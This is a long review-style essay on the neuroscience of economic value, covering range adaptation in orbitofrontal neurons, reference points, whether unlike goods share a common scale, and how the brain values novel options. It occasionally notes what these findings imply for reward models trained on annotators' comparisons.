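The usual explanation for relative values is efficient coding, an idea from Barlow's 1961 work on the senses. If a neuron's limited firing range had to cover every reward an animal might meet, the amounts of juice currently on offer would take up only a small part of it, and noise would obscure the differences between them. A neuron that spreads its whole firing range over the current values can signal those differences more clearly.

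Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that neurons in the OFC of monkeys adapt in this way. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) studied "offer value" cells, each of which tracks the value of one juice. Their firing rate changes almost linearly with the amount on offer, and the slope is steeper when the range of offers is narrower. A cell that can add 20 impulses a second would add four for each drop if the offers went up to five drops, but only two if they went up to ten.

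Cox and Kable (2014), in *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, found evidence of the same adaptation in people. Their participants chose between a fixed immediate payment and various delayed payments, whose values covered either a narrow or a wide range. The fMRI signal adapted to the range in several areas that track value, including the vmPFC and ventral striatum. But the adaptation may be incomplete. In the experiment described in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, the monkeys' choices and OFC neurons adapted only partially to the current range, and still reflected the broader range of past rewards.

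According to Rustichini and colleagues, each offer value cell adapts to the recent range of its own juice and ignores the value of the other juice on offer. By contrast, many of the OFC neurons that Yamada and colleagues recorded tracked the value of one option relative to the other.

Range adaptation could cause serious mistakes. Suppose juice A comes in amounts up to two drops and juice B in amounts up to five. One drop of A and two and a half drops of B would each bring their cells to half of the maximum firing rate, so a circuit that compared only firing rates would treat them as equal. If the experimenter then offered up to ten drops of B, the circuit would treat one drop of A as equal to five drops of B once the cells adapted, although the monkey's taste had not changed.

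Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. If nothing corrected for the adaptation, the exchange rate should have changed by a factor of about two. The average ratio between the two parts of the session was 1.006, so the monkeys' preferences hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a later stage of the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation, and suggest that the connections from these cells change strength to match the range. No one has observed this correction directly.

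They also used a mathematical model to show that adaptation is worthwhile even if a later stage corrects for it, because it makes choices less noisy. The model predicts less consistent choices when the range is wide, which matched the results from 164 sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys lost about 5% as much value as they would have lost by choosing at random. In a simulation, making the choice curve half as steep raised this loss to 15%, and a tenth as steep raised it to 55%.

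These monkeys' preferences stayed stable, while people in the learning experiments made large errors. One possible reason is that the monkeys chose between the same two juices throughout, so their brains had many chances to adjust one scale to the other, whereas the people had never compared symbols from different groups before the test.

### How a reference point differs from a range

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they own or expect. Someone who expected a £1,000 bonus and receives £600 has lost £400 by this measure, while a colleague who expected nothing has gained £600. If $x$ is the distance from the reference point, the theory's value function is:

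$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 makes each extra pound matter less the further the outcome is from the reference point. A multiplier $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\alpha$ at 0.88 and $\lambda$ at 2.25. With these figures, the value of gaining £100 is about 58 and the value of losing £100 is about −129, so most people should refuse a bet with equal chances of each.

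Values measured from a reference point are found by subtracting that point from each outcome. Moving it can turn a gain into a loss, but it changes the difference in value between two outcomes only through the value function's curvature and the extra weight on losses. Range normalization subtracts the worst option's value and then divides by the range, so no value falls below zero. Widening the range shrinks the difference between two outcomes without turning any gain into a loss.

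Range normalization and reference points make different predictions about two equally valuable options that are each the best in their own set. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, taught people one set of options worth 70, 60 and 50 points and another worth 70, 40 and 10. Range normalization gives both 70-point options a value of 1. If the reference point is the average of the set, the first is a gain of 10 and the second a gain of 30. When people first had to choose between the two, 74% chose the one from the wider set. This result fits a reference point at the average and contradicts range normalization, but the divisive rule predicts the same preference, because the wider set has the smaller total.

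In *The Neurobiology of Reference-Dependent Value Computation*, De Martino and colleagues (2009) looked for reference points in the brain by scanning people as they bought and sold lottery tickets. People put a higher price on a ticket when they owned it, as expected if giving it up counts as a loss. Activity in the OFC and dorsal striatum correlated with the ticket's expected value, while activity in the ventral striatum correlated with how much ownership distorted the price. The brain may therefore represent both kinds of value at once, although these correlations don't show which one determines the choice.

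Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues (2017), in *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*, derive both subtraction and rescaling from a single principle. They assume that people hold a belief about the average reward in a context and update it whenever they see a new reward. The value of a reward $R$ is the size of that update:

$$V = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_R^2}\,(R - \mu)$$

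Here $\mu$ is the average reward the person expects, $\sigma_C^2$ is their uncertainty about that average, and $\sigma_R^2$ is how much individual rewards vary around it. The expected average is the reference point, and the fraction in front sets the scale. If both variances are 100, the fraction is 0.5, so a reward of 50 has a value of +5 if the person expected 40 and −5 if they expected 60. If the variance of individual rewards rises to 300, the +5 falls to +2.5.

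This fits earlier experiments by the same group, in which people treated the same reward as worth more in blocks where the average was low. If people remembered these values instead of the rewards themselves, that would also explain the errors across contexts. The model can also reproduce the decline and recovery in choices among three snacks, if we assume that people consider the options one at a time and update their expectations after each. But Rigoli and colleagues fitted the theory to effects that were already known, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new effect would be.

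### Other explanations for the errors

People might make the same errors without rescaling values. Touchard and Hayes considered a learner that adds up the rewards it notices from each option, whereas most models average them. The total for each option fades at a constant rate, so it settles at a level proportional to the option's average reward multiplied by how often the learner notices the option's outcome. Suppose people notice the outcome of an 18-point symbol on 90% of trials, because they usually choose it, and the outcome of a 21-point symbol on only 60%, because they usually reject it. The products are 16.2 and 12.6, so the worse symbol gets the higher total.

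The researchers used an eye tracker to test whether people attend to outcomes in this lopsided way. Participants looked at outcomes less over the trials, but looked at those of chosen and rejected symbols about equally often. Models that mixed absolute and relative values fitted 80% of participants best, and adding eye movements to the models tended to worsen the fit. People can attend to something without looking at it, so these results don't rule out the attention account, but they remove its most direct support.

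Molinaro and Collins propose that reaching a goal is rewarding in itself. In their model, people learn from a weighted mixture of the points they receive and a bonus for picking the best option available. To test this, they taught 50 people two sets of three symbols, worth an average of 14, 50 and 86 points. All three symbols in a set sometimes appeared together. On other trials, the 50-point symbol appeared with the 14-point symbol in one set, so choosing it met the goal, and with the 86-point symbol in the other. The two 50-point symbols had the same average value and their sets had the same range, so range normalization predicts no preference between them.

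In 76% of choices between the two middle symbols, people picked the one that had often been the best available, and they rated it at 56 points against 39 for the other. Molinaro and Collins had preregistered this prediction, and they found the same preference in a second group. Range normalization would also predict the preference if participants treated each pair as a separate context. The preference remained, however, in a control version that kept the unavailable symbol on the screen to test this explanation. Results on older data were less decisive. The goal model fitted more people than range normalization did in the experiment with 800 participants, but slightly fewer in another with 60.

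A simpler possibility is that people tend to repeat past choices. Wagner and colleagues combined ordinary learning of average rewards with a bias toward each option, which grows when a person chooses it and shrinks when they pass it over. People choose the best option more often when it is in an easy group, so they build up a larger bias toward it and carry that bias into new choices.

Their most direct test used pairs of options that sometimes paid a small prize. In the first versions, people saw two pairs equally often. The better option in each pair paid equally often, about 70% of the time in most versions, but one had a much worse partner than the other. When people chose between the two better options, 73% picked the one with the much worse partner, which is the usual context effect. The researchers then ran a version in which one pair paid 70% and 50% of the time and was shown 50 times,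 while the other paid 70% and 40% and was shown only 30 times. This time, only 29% preferred the 70% option with the worse partner. The repetition model predicts this reversal, but the goal model and a reference point at the average of each pair both predict that the option with the worse partner should still win.

Wagner and colleagues compared the models on 15 datasets from about 700 people, and the repetition model fitted best in 12. Two of these datasets came from Bavard and Palminteri's experiments with the blocked symbols. In those two, the repetition model fitted best for more than half of the participants, and the improved range model for fewer than a fifth. Repetition could also explain the result that Molinaro and Collins predicted, because people would have chosen the middle symbol far more often when its competitor was worth 14 points than when the competitor was worth 86.

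The case for repetition is incomplete. Showing a pair more often also gives people more chances to learn about it, and participants were more certain about the options they had chosen often, so some of the preference may be caution about less familiar options. All the tasks used stable rewards, which make repeating a choice a good policy. Wagner and colleagues do not claim that normalization is absent, and Touchard and Hayes did not compare the mixed models that did well in their study with a repetition model.

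Which account is right affects what a reward model learns from annotators. Annotators seldom see the same response twice, so a habit of repeating choices would have little effect on their comparisons. A reference point would also have little effect unless one response counted as a gain and the other as a loss, because subtracting the same amount from the values of both responses does not change the difference between them. Range normalization could have a clearer effect. If annotators adapt to the range of quality they have recently seen, they should choose less consistently between the same two responses after a batch of widely varying quality than after a uniform one. A reward model trained on those less consistent choices would learn a smaller gap between the two responses' scores.

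## Whether the brain puts unlike goods on one scale

Most tests of normalization and reference points used one kind of reward at a time, such as points, juice or snacks. People also choose between things that have little in common, such as a concert ticket and a pair of shoes. According to the common-currency hypothesis, they can do this because the brain represents the value of unlike goods on one shared scale. Divisive normalization needs a scale like this because its formula adds up the values of all the options in the context, and the values of a ticket and a pair of shoes can only be added if they are in the same units.

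Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, define the hypothesis strictly before arguing against it. Each option must have a single value on a scale that covers goods as different as food, water and free time. The scale must be cardinal, so that the differences between values are meaningful as well as their order. An option's value must also stay the same whatever it is compared with, so a ticket worth 8 next to a pair of shoes is still worth 8 next to a holiday. A normalized signal fails this last condition, but a defender can argue that the common currency is found one step earlier, in the values that the brain normalizes.

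Researchers often conflate three claims about whether the brain values unlike goods on one scale. The weakest is that the same brain region responds to many kinds of reward. A stronger claim is that different goods of equal value produce the same pattern of activity in that region. The strongest is that choices depend on that pattern. If some neurons in the region tracked food and others tracked money, only the weakest claim would be true.

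### Regions that respond to many rewards

The weakest claim, that the same brain regions track the value of different kinds of goods, has good support. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many scanning experiments, identify these regions as the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) lists snacks, DVDs, pastimes, attractive faces and social interactions among the rewards whose value they track.

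In these results, a region that seems to track value might only track importance, or salience, because more valuable prizes also attract more attention. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, separated the two by including punishments. Eighteen people in a scanner saw shapes that signalled a possible money gain, money loss, pleasant face or electric shock to the ankle, and rated each shape's pleasantness from 1 to 9. A strong shock has very low value but high salience, so a value signal should rise steadily from the worst outcomes to the best, while a salience signal should be high at both ends and low in the middle.

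Zhang and colleagues took the locations of the vmPFC and ventral striatum from a meta-analysis. Average activity in the vmPFC varied with value and showed no significant effect of salience, while activity in the ventral striatum varied with both. The finer pattern of activity in the vmPFC also differed between money, faces and shocks, so the region represents what kind of outcome is coming as well as how good it is. But each point in a brain scan covers many neurons, so separate groups of neurons within one point could respond to different goods.

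### Decoding value across senses and goals

Researchers look for a shared pattern by training a decoder on one kind of good and testing it on another. The decoder is a program that learns to tell high-value trials from low-value ones by the activity at many neighbouring points in the scan. If the brain used unrelated patterns for the two goods, the decoder would do no better than chance on the second. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used this method to predict value or preference across categories of goods from activity in the vmPFC. Both studies used only rewards, so their decoders may have picked up salience rather than value.

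Shuster and Levy tested whether the pattern is the same for options people see and options they hear. Their 26 participants chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery with a prize of up to 75. They read the prize and the chance of winning on some trials and heard them on others. A decoder trained on one type of trial and tested on the other was right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

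That average covers only the points where the decoder beat chance significantly, so it overstates how well value can be decoded from the region as a whole. When the researchers searched the whole brain, they got almost the same figure in parts of the amygdala, thalamus and cerebellum, so the accuracy is not specific to the vmPFC. The prizes were also always money, and people may simply think of the same number whether they read "45" or hear "forty-five".

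*Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024) used options without numbers. Twenty people chose between coloured checkerboards, between tones, or between one of each, and had to learn from recent outcomes which option was more likely to be rewarded. In the vmPFC, a value decoder trained on one sense also worked on the other. In the OFC, decoding worked across different stimuli of the same sense but failed across senses, and the areas that tracked the value of sounds and of images were about two centimetres apart. The brain therefore seems to hold both a shared code for value and separate codes for each sense.

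In a control task in the same study, participants followed instructions about which stimulus to pick, so they had no need to work out values. The separate signals in the OFC disappeared, but activity in the vmPFC remained. Dang and colleagues infer that the vmPFC has a general role in reaching a choice, and some of what looks like a common currency there may reflect the choice itself. This study also used only money as a reward.

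Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, varied the purpose that a good served. Thirty people imagined being stranded on an island and rated how useful 120 everyday items would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair burns well but makes a poor anchor, and the two ratings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.12. When participants later chose between items in the scanner, vmPFC activity tracked an item's usefulness for the current goal, but not its usefulness for the other goal or its price.

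The researchers then trained a decoder on one goal and tested it on the other. In the vmPFC, it was right 52.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% when tested on the goal it was trained on. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.0%, which is chance. This suggests that what counts as valuable changes with the goal, but that the vmPFC represents "very useful" the same way for both. However, the effect is tiny, and the difference between regions was not statistically significant. Participants also never had to choose between a good fire-starter and a good anchor, which is the kind of choice that would need a common currency.

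### The continuity axiom

A different kind of test starts from economic theory. Expected utility theory gives four rules, or axioms, that a person's choices must obey if they are to look like the choices of someone maximizing a single quantity. The continuity axiom concerns three options of which the person prefers A to B and B to C. It requires that there be some probability $p$, between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise:

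$$p\,A + (1-p)\,C \sim B$$

Suppose A is £100, B is £40 and C is nothing, and a person is indifferent between £40 for certain and a 50% chance of £100. If nothing is worth 0 and £100 is worth 1, then £40 is worth 0.5. Other options that rank between A and C can be placed on the scale in the same way. The axiom fails if one outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. For example, someone violates it if they would trade £40 for £100, but not if the trade carried any risk of death, however small.

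Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, applied this test to monkeys and to single neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. They offered two monkeys a choice between a fixed amount of juice and a gamble on a larger amount, and varied the gamble's probability to find the point at which each monkey chose the two equally often. Both monkeys shifted gradually from the safe option to the gamble as its probability rose, as the axiom requires. They also liked risk, and were often indifferent between the two options when the gamble yielded less juice on average.

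The researchers then looked for indifference points in the neurons, meaning the probability at which a cell responds equally to both options. In a second task, the monkeys saw two options one after the other, each with its own probability and amount. While the first option was on the screen, 28 of 233 neurons responded to both its probability and its amount. In 16 of these 28, the indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's own across different sets of options. Any cell that fires more for larger rewards and for more likely ones will have some indifference point, so the important result is that these points matched the monkey's preferences.

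The experiment is good evidence that some neurons combine the probability and amount of a reward into one number. But it used only one liquid, so it did not test whether unlike goods share a scale.

It also cannot show that choices depend on such neurons, which is the strongest claim and the least supported. Grabenhorst and colleagues note that damage to the amygdala alters economic decisions in monkeys and people, and the OFC stimulation experiments mentioned earlier suggest that the OFC helps compare offers. But damage and stimulation disturb everything a region does. A convincing experiment would have to change only the shared value signal and show that choices between unlike goods shift by the amount expected from that change.

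### Choosing without a stored value

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. A person deciding between an orange and a car needs no precise value for either, because they will want the orange if they are thirsty and the car if they have to travel. If two options are nearly the same, the person can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice.

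Several proposed ways of choosing involve no overall value. A person using the priority heuristic, for example, compares the options on one dimension and moves on to the next only if that doesn't settle the choice. This rule reproduces many of the patterns in risky choice that prospect theory was meant to explain.

A learner can also acquire a policy, a tendency to choose one action over others, without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard algorithm may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 and always take the third action. It gets as much juice as possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

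Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri's group as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned about one pair of options that sometimes paid money and another pair that sometimes cost them money. They later tended to prefer the better option from the losing pair to the worse option from the winning pair, even though the option from the winning pair was clearly worth more. Range normalization predicts the same mistake, so the result is consistent with people learning either a policy or a rescaled value.

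The neural evidence is similarly ambiguous. In a 1999 study of monkeys' OFC, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Defenders of stored values can attribute this to range adaptation. Hayden and Niv reply that a signal that already depends on the alternatives looks like the result of a comparison and cannot be an input to that comparison.

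Hayden and Niv propose a sharper test of whether neurons represent value on a common scale. If they do, two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice shown together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.2 millilitres. The test works even if each extra drop is worth less than the last, because the total amount is the same. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run it.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that no universal scale exists. They say people compare things only with respect to a "covering value", a standard that suits the occasion. A university choosing a lecturer might care about both research and teaching. One candidate has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The university can compare the two citation scores or the two teaching ratings, but Walasek and Brown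 deny that there is any answer to whether 22 points of citation score outweigh 3 points of teaching. People can still make trade-offs within a covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both matter only for teaching, a very outgoing candidate might make up for being slightly less conscientious.

When two covering values conflict, a person can decide by one of them alone or count how many each option wins. Counting wins can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments ranked on seven features. The first is best on three features and the other two are each best on two, so the first wins. If the second is removed, the third beats the first on four of the seven features, and the preference reverses. This reversal involves no normalization and no overall value for any apartment. A third option's influence on a choice is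 therefore weak evidence that the brain has rescaled a common value.

Walasek and Brown concede that it is difficult to prove that no universal scale exists. They argue that inconsistent choices are less puzzling without one. Other theories can explain many of the same inconsistencies.

### Neurons that compare like with like

Perkins and Rich (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each option appeared as two coloured bars, one for each attribute, so an eye tracker could show which attribute the monkey was looking at. A taller bar meant a better drink in some colours and a worse one in others.

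The colours helped to reveal how the monkeys chose. The monkeys coped well when the two bars of one drink followed opposite rules, which should have been hard if they first worked out a total for each drink. Their accuracy fell when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too, which suggests that they were comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Their eyes also moved more often between matching bars than between the two bars of one drink.

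Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). At any moment, only about 10% responded to both attributes of the chosen drink as neurons encoding overall value would, while 20–30% responded to a single attribute. About a fifth of a second after the monkey looked at a bar, neurons tended to fire more if that attribute was good and less if the matching attribute of the other drink was good. The other attribute of the same drink had no detectable effect. When the monkey looked at the matching bar instead, the two effects swapped. No more than about 10% of neurons showed a significant effect at any time, but the pattern was the same in both animals.

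These results seem to conflict with the amygdala recordings, in which some neurons did combine two attributes. The tasks may explain the difference as much as the brain regions do. The amygdala neurons combined probability and amount while the monkey could see only the first option, whereas Perkins and Rich showed everything at once. They suggest that the OFC may combine attributes before a choice only when information about the other option is not yet available. Annotators who read two responses side by side also see everything at once, so they could compare accuracy with accuracy and tone with tone.

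### Trading off goods with nothing in common

Defenders of a common currency have several replies, which Walasek and Brown try to answer. One is that people make some trade-offs easily. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Baron argues that she would accept the treatment without hesitation, so she must be able to weigh the two risks. Walasek and Brown answer that she could make the same choice by following a simple rule that involves no trade-offs.

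Another reply is that natural selection gave us a single currency, reproductive fitness. Walasek and Brown think evolution more likely gave us separate preferences, such as for sugary drinks and for symmetrical faces, with no way to exchange one for the other.

The most serious reply is that comparing attributes works only if the options share them. Two drinks can be compared on sweetness, but a meal and a concert ticket have few attributes in common, and people often make such choices. Perkins and Rich accept that these choices may require overall values, and that the evidence for comparing overall values is stronger in the vmPFC than in the OFC. They also mention that people might instead judge each attribute separately and accept or reject the option.

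When options do share attributes, choices alone cannot settle the question. The monkeys' choices fitted a weighted sum of sweetness $s$ and probability $p$. For two drinks A and B, with weights $w_s$ and $w_p$, the difference between the totals is:

$$(w_s s_A + w_p p_A) - (w_s s_B + w_p p_B) = w_s(s_A - s_B) + w_p(p_A - p_B)$$

One method adds up a value for each drink and then compares the totals, while the other compares the drinks on each attribute and then adds up the differences. Suppose sweetness has a weight of 2 and probability a weight of 1. Drink A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, and drink B scores 2 and 5. The weighted totals are 10 and 9, so A leads by 1. Comparing the weighted attributes puts A ahead by 4 on sweetness and behind by 3 on probability, so it again leads by 1. The two methods always agree, and taking logarithms extends the result to values that multiply,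 such as probability times amount.

Both methods need the weights, which act as an exchange rate between sweetness and probability. Consistent trade-offs are evidence that the chooser has some exchange rate, which counts against the strictest forms of incommensurability. They are not evidence that the brain stores a total for each option, because the chooser may have worked out only the differences between the options. Someone choosing between a meal and a concert ticket may work out the exchange rate on the spot. A reward model reduces several objectives to one number, but it could accurately predict the choices of annotators who never form such a number, provided their trade-offs are consistent.

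## How the brain values options it has never met

In most of the experiments described so far, people and monkeys chose between things they already knew, such as snacks, juices or symbols whose payoffs they had learned over many trials. They could rely on values stored in memory. A novel option, one the chooser has never experienced, has no stored value, so the brain has to build one from something else.

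People often judge the value of things they have never tried. In an article for the University of Oxford, the neuroscientist Alessandro Bongioanni recalls a first visit to a Thai restaurant where every dish was new. Bongioanni knew beef and oysters but had never tried fried beef in oyster sauce, and still guessed it would be better than the chicken in coconut soup.

A diner could guess how good an unfamiliar dish will be in at least three ways. They could combine memories of its ingredients. They could score it on features that all foods share, such as saltiness and richness, and weight each feature by how much it has mattered in other dishes. Or they could imagine eating the dish and judge how pleasant that would be. These methods overlap, since people need memories to imagine anything, but they fail in different cases.

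### Combining memories of familiar foods

The most direct evidence for combining memories comes from a 2013 experiment by Barron, Dolan and Behrens. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017) cites it as a sign that memory contributes to value. The experimenters made 13 new foods by pairing familiar ones that people don't normally eat together, such as tea and jelly, beetroot and custard, or pesto and Nutella. Nineteen participants saw these foods and learned their names, but could not taste or smell them. They then lay in a brain scanner and chose between two of the foods at a time, knowing that they would have to eat whatever they picked on one randomly selected trial.

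Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a strip along the inner surface of the frontal lobes that includes the vmPFC, tracked the value of the chosen food, even when people had never eaten it. This result alone doesn't show where the value came from.

The researchers used repetition suppression to test whether imagining tea-jelly reactivates the neurons that represent tea. Neurons that have just responded to something usually respond less when it comes up again. If imagining tea-jelly does reactivate the tea neurons, the response to it should be weaker just after a person has thought of tea than just after they have thought of avocado. This method can help distinguish groups of neurons that share a single point in a brain scan.

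The researchers picked two of the new foods for each participant and let them taste the four ingredients. Pictures of the foods could have caused suppression simply by looking alike, so participants learned to associate each of the six items with two abstract pink shapes. In the scanner, a shape appeared for 0.8 seconds, and the participant vividly imagined the food that went with it. Each person did this 720 times over three sessions.

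In the first session, the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, both responded less to a new food when it followed one of its own ingredients than when it followed an unrelated ingredient. The medial prefrontal cortex also responded less to tea after jelly than after avocado. The researchers infer that people thought of both ingredients at once while working out what tea-jelly would be like, and that this linked the two memories.

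A second group of 20 people (one later excluded) tasted each of the 13 foods once before the experiment. Their brains showed less suppression, which suggests that a single taste gives a food its own representation. Repeated imagining seemed to do the same. In the group that had not tasted the foods, suppression shrank after the first session, even though participants became more accurate at the imagining task and their medial prefrontal cortex kept tracking the value of their choices.

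The evidence for these changes is weaker than the evidence for the initial suppression. Many of the tests were one-sided, so they could detect a difference only in the expected direction. The difference between the two groups in how far an ingredient suppressed the medial prefrontal response to the new food had a p-value of 0.053, which would be about 0.11 in a two-sided test. The decline after the first session had a p-value of 0.024 in both regions, or about 0.048 if two-sided. The difference between the groups was clearer in the hippocampus (p = 0.003), but all of these results need replication because each group had only 19 people.

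Enkavi and colleagues found that people with a damaged hippocampus choose less consistently between familiar foods, which would be surprising if experience gave each option a stored value of its own. They compared 31 epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage, 30 patients whose epilepsy started elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs of candy bars, and the researchers counted sets of three choices that went in a circle, such as Rolo over Bounty, Bounty over Mars, and Mars over Rolo. Choosing at random would produce a circle in 25% of sets. The patients with hippocampal damage produced one in 6.1% of sets, compared with 3.4% for the other patients and 2.8% for healthy people.

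When the task was to pick the larger of two numbers, all three groups made circular choices in at most 1% of sets. But the number task was much easier, so the patients may have struggled with hard choices in general. Still, among the 16 patients with analysable scans, those with more damage were less consistent.

People may therefore partly rebuild the value of familiar things each time they choose. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) supports this with a model that revises each item's value over the course of the task. The revised values explained vmPFC activity better than fixed ones did. New and familiar options probably differ in how much of their value the brain has to construct.

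### New combinations of amount and probability

In *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys*, Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues (2021) tested whether macaques can also value new options. Each option was a group of dots. The colour showed how much juice was on offer, and the number of dots showed the probability of getting it. The monkeys knew some combinations of colour and number very well, and they worked out the values of combinations they had never seen without further training.

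Brain scans suggested that the medial frontal cortex compared new options differently from familiar ones, while the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) held values for specific objects. This may help explain why, as Shih and colleagues observed, value signals often appear in the OFC of monkeys but seldom in scans of the human OFC. Bongioanni points out that monkeys usually train for months on the same few options, whereas people in scanners often make choices that are new to them.

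The researchers then aimed ultrasound at the medial frontal cortex, which disrupts activity there for an hour or two without surgery. This changed how the monkeys valued new options, but ultrasound aimed at neighbouring tissue did not. According to Bongioanni, the monkeys behaved as if they could no longer combine the features of a new option into a whole. The experiment with new foods didn't intervene on brain activity, so it could show only that the medial prefrontal cortex was active during valuation. This one shows that the region contributes to valuation, at least in macaques.

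### Whether the brain uses a map of options

Bongioanni and colleagues also proposed how the medial frontal cortex combines amount and probability. The entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. These places form a hexagonal pattern that helps the animal keep track of where it is. The medial frontal cortex might use a similar code for a map with amount on one axis and probability on the other. Each option is a point on the map, and comparing two options means moving from one point to the other. A combination the monkey has never seen still has a position on the map, so the monkey can relate it to the combinations it knows.

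fMRI cannot detect single grid cells. Researchers look instead for a signal that rises and falls six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle:

$$\text{signal} \propto \cos\big(6(\theta - \phi)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from one option to the other on the map, and $\phi$ is the orientation of the grid. If $\phi$ is 0, the signal peaks at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, and is lowest at 30°, 90°, 150° and so on. Swapping the two options turns the direction by 180°, which leaves the signal unchanged. The signal therefore cannot indicate which option is better, and a brain with such a map would still need to work out values from the map.

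Researchers disagree about whether the human vmPFC has a code like this. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (Nitsch, Garvert and colleagues, 2024) discusses human data in which subjective value described vmPFC activity better than a grid-like code did. In the paper's own experiment, 46 people watched the values of two options change step by step and predicted which would be worth more at the next step. The researchers found a grid-like signal in the entorhinal cortex but not in the vmPFC, where activity tracked the difference in value between the options. However, the axes of this map were the values of the two options, whereas the axes of the macaques' map were two features of a single option, and a brain could use one kind of map and not the other.

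Other human studies did find a grid-like signal in the medial prefrontal cortex. *Inferences on a Multidimensional Social Hierarchy Use a Grid-like Code* (2021) reports this signal there and in the entorhinal cortex when people inferred new relationships within a social hierarchy. Orloff, Park and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to the macaque one in *A cognitive map of a subjective value space*. In their study, 35 people chose between shapes that stood for different amounts and probabilities of reward. They found a plain value signal in the vmPFC and grid-like signals in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex. The entorhinal grid-like signal was stronger when the researchers stretched the map to match each person's attitude to risk. Their report is a conference abstract, and the p-values for these grid-like effects are between 0.02 and 0.05.

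In *A cognitive map for value-guided choice in ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Veselic, Muller and colleagues found a grid-like code for amount and probability in the vmPFC across two sets of electrode recordings from macaques. Neurons there also represented the value of the chosen option, and the two signals appeared on separate cycles of the theta rhythm, a slow oscillation in brain activity. The macaque vmPFC therefore seems to contain both a map and a plain value signal, and a method as slow as fMRI could easily miss one of them.

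Whether new choices depend on the map is still unknown, because the ultrasound may have affected them by disturbing some other computation.

### Weighing features

A chooser can also value something new without recalling any particular experience, by adding up its features. If an option has features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and the chooser gives each a weight, the value is:

$$V = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

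A person learns how much weight to give each feature from options they already know, then applies those weights to any new option with the same kinds of features. To test this account, researchers estimate the weights from some of a person's ratings and use them to predict the rest.

In *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017) had 23 hungry people bid up to $3 for each of 56 foods. Afterwards, participants estimated how much fat, sodium, carbohydrate, sugar, protein and vitamins each food contained. The researchers predicted each food's bid from these estimates, using weights fitted to the other 55 foods. They tried all 64 combinations of the six nutrients, and the best one used fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. Those four estimates predicted bids better than the nutrients on the label or total calories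 did, so the bids depended on what people believed about a food.

The predictions for left-out foods beat chance at p < 0.01, even after a correction for trying 64 models. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the p-value doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were. Although the statistical model was not fitted to these foods, participants rated an average of just 1.4 of the 56 as completely unfamiliar, so they could have bid from memory.

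The scans offer some evidence that the brain uses these features. The researchers could use activity in the outer part of the OFC to decode how much of each of the four nutrients people believed a food contained. The inner part represented overall value but not the nutrients, and its activity became more closely coupled with that of the outer part while people were valuing a food. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the inner part combines the nutrients into a value.

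In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) used options that participants were much less likely to have a stored value for. Six people each rated 1,000 different paintings from 0 to 3 over four days of scanning. Their model used simple features such as hue and brightness, along with judgments by 13 people familiar with art of how abstract, dynamic, warm and emotionally positive each painting was. With separate weights for each participant, it predicted ratings of paintings it had not been fitted to better than chance (p < 0.001).

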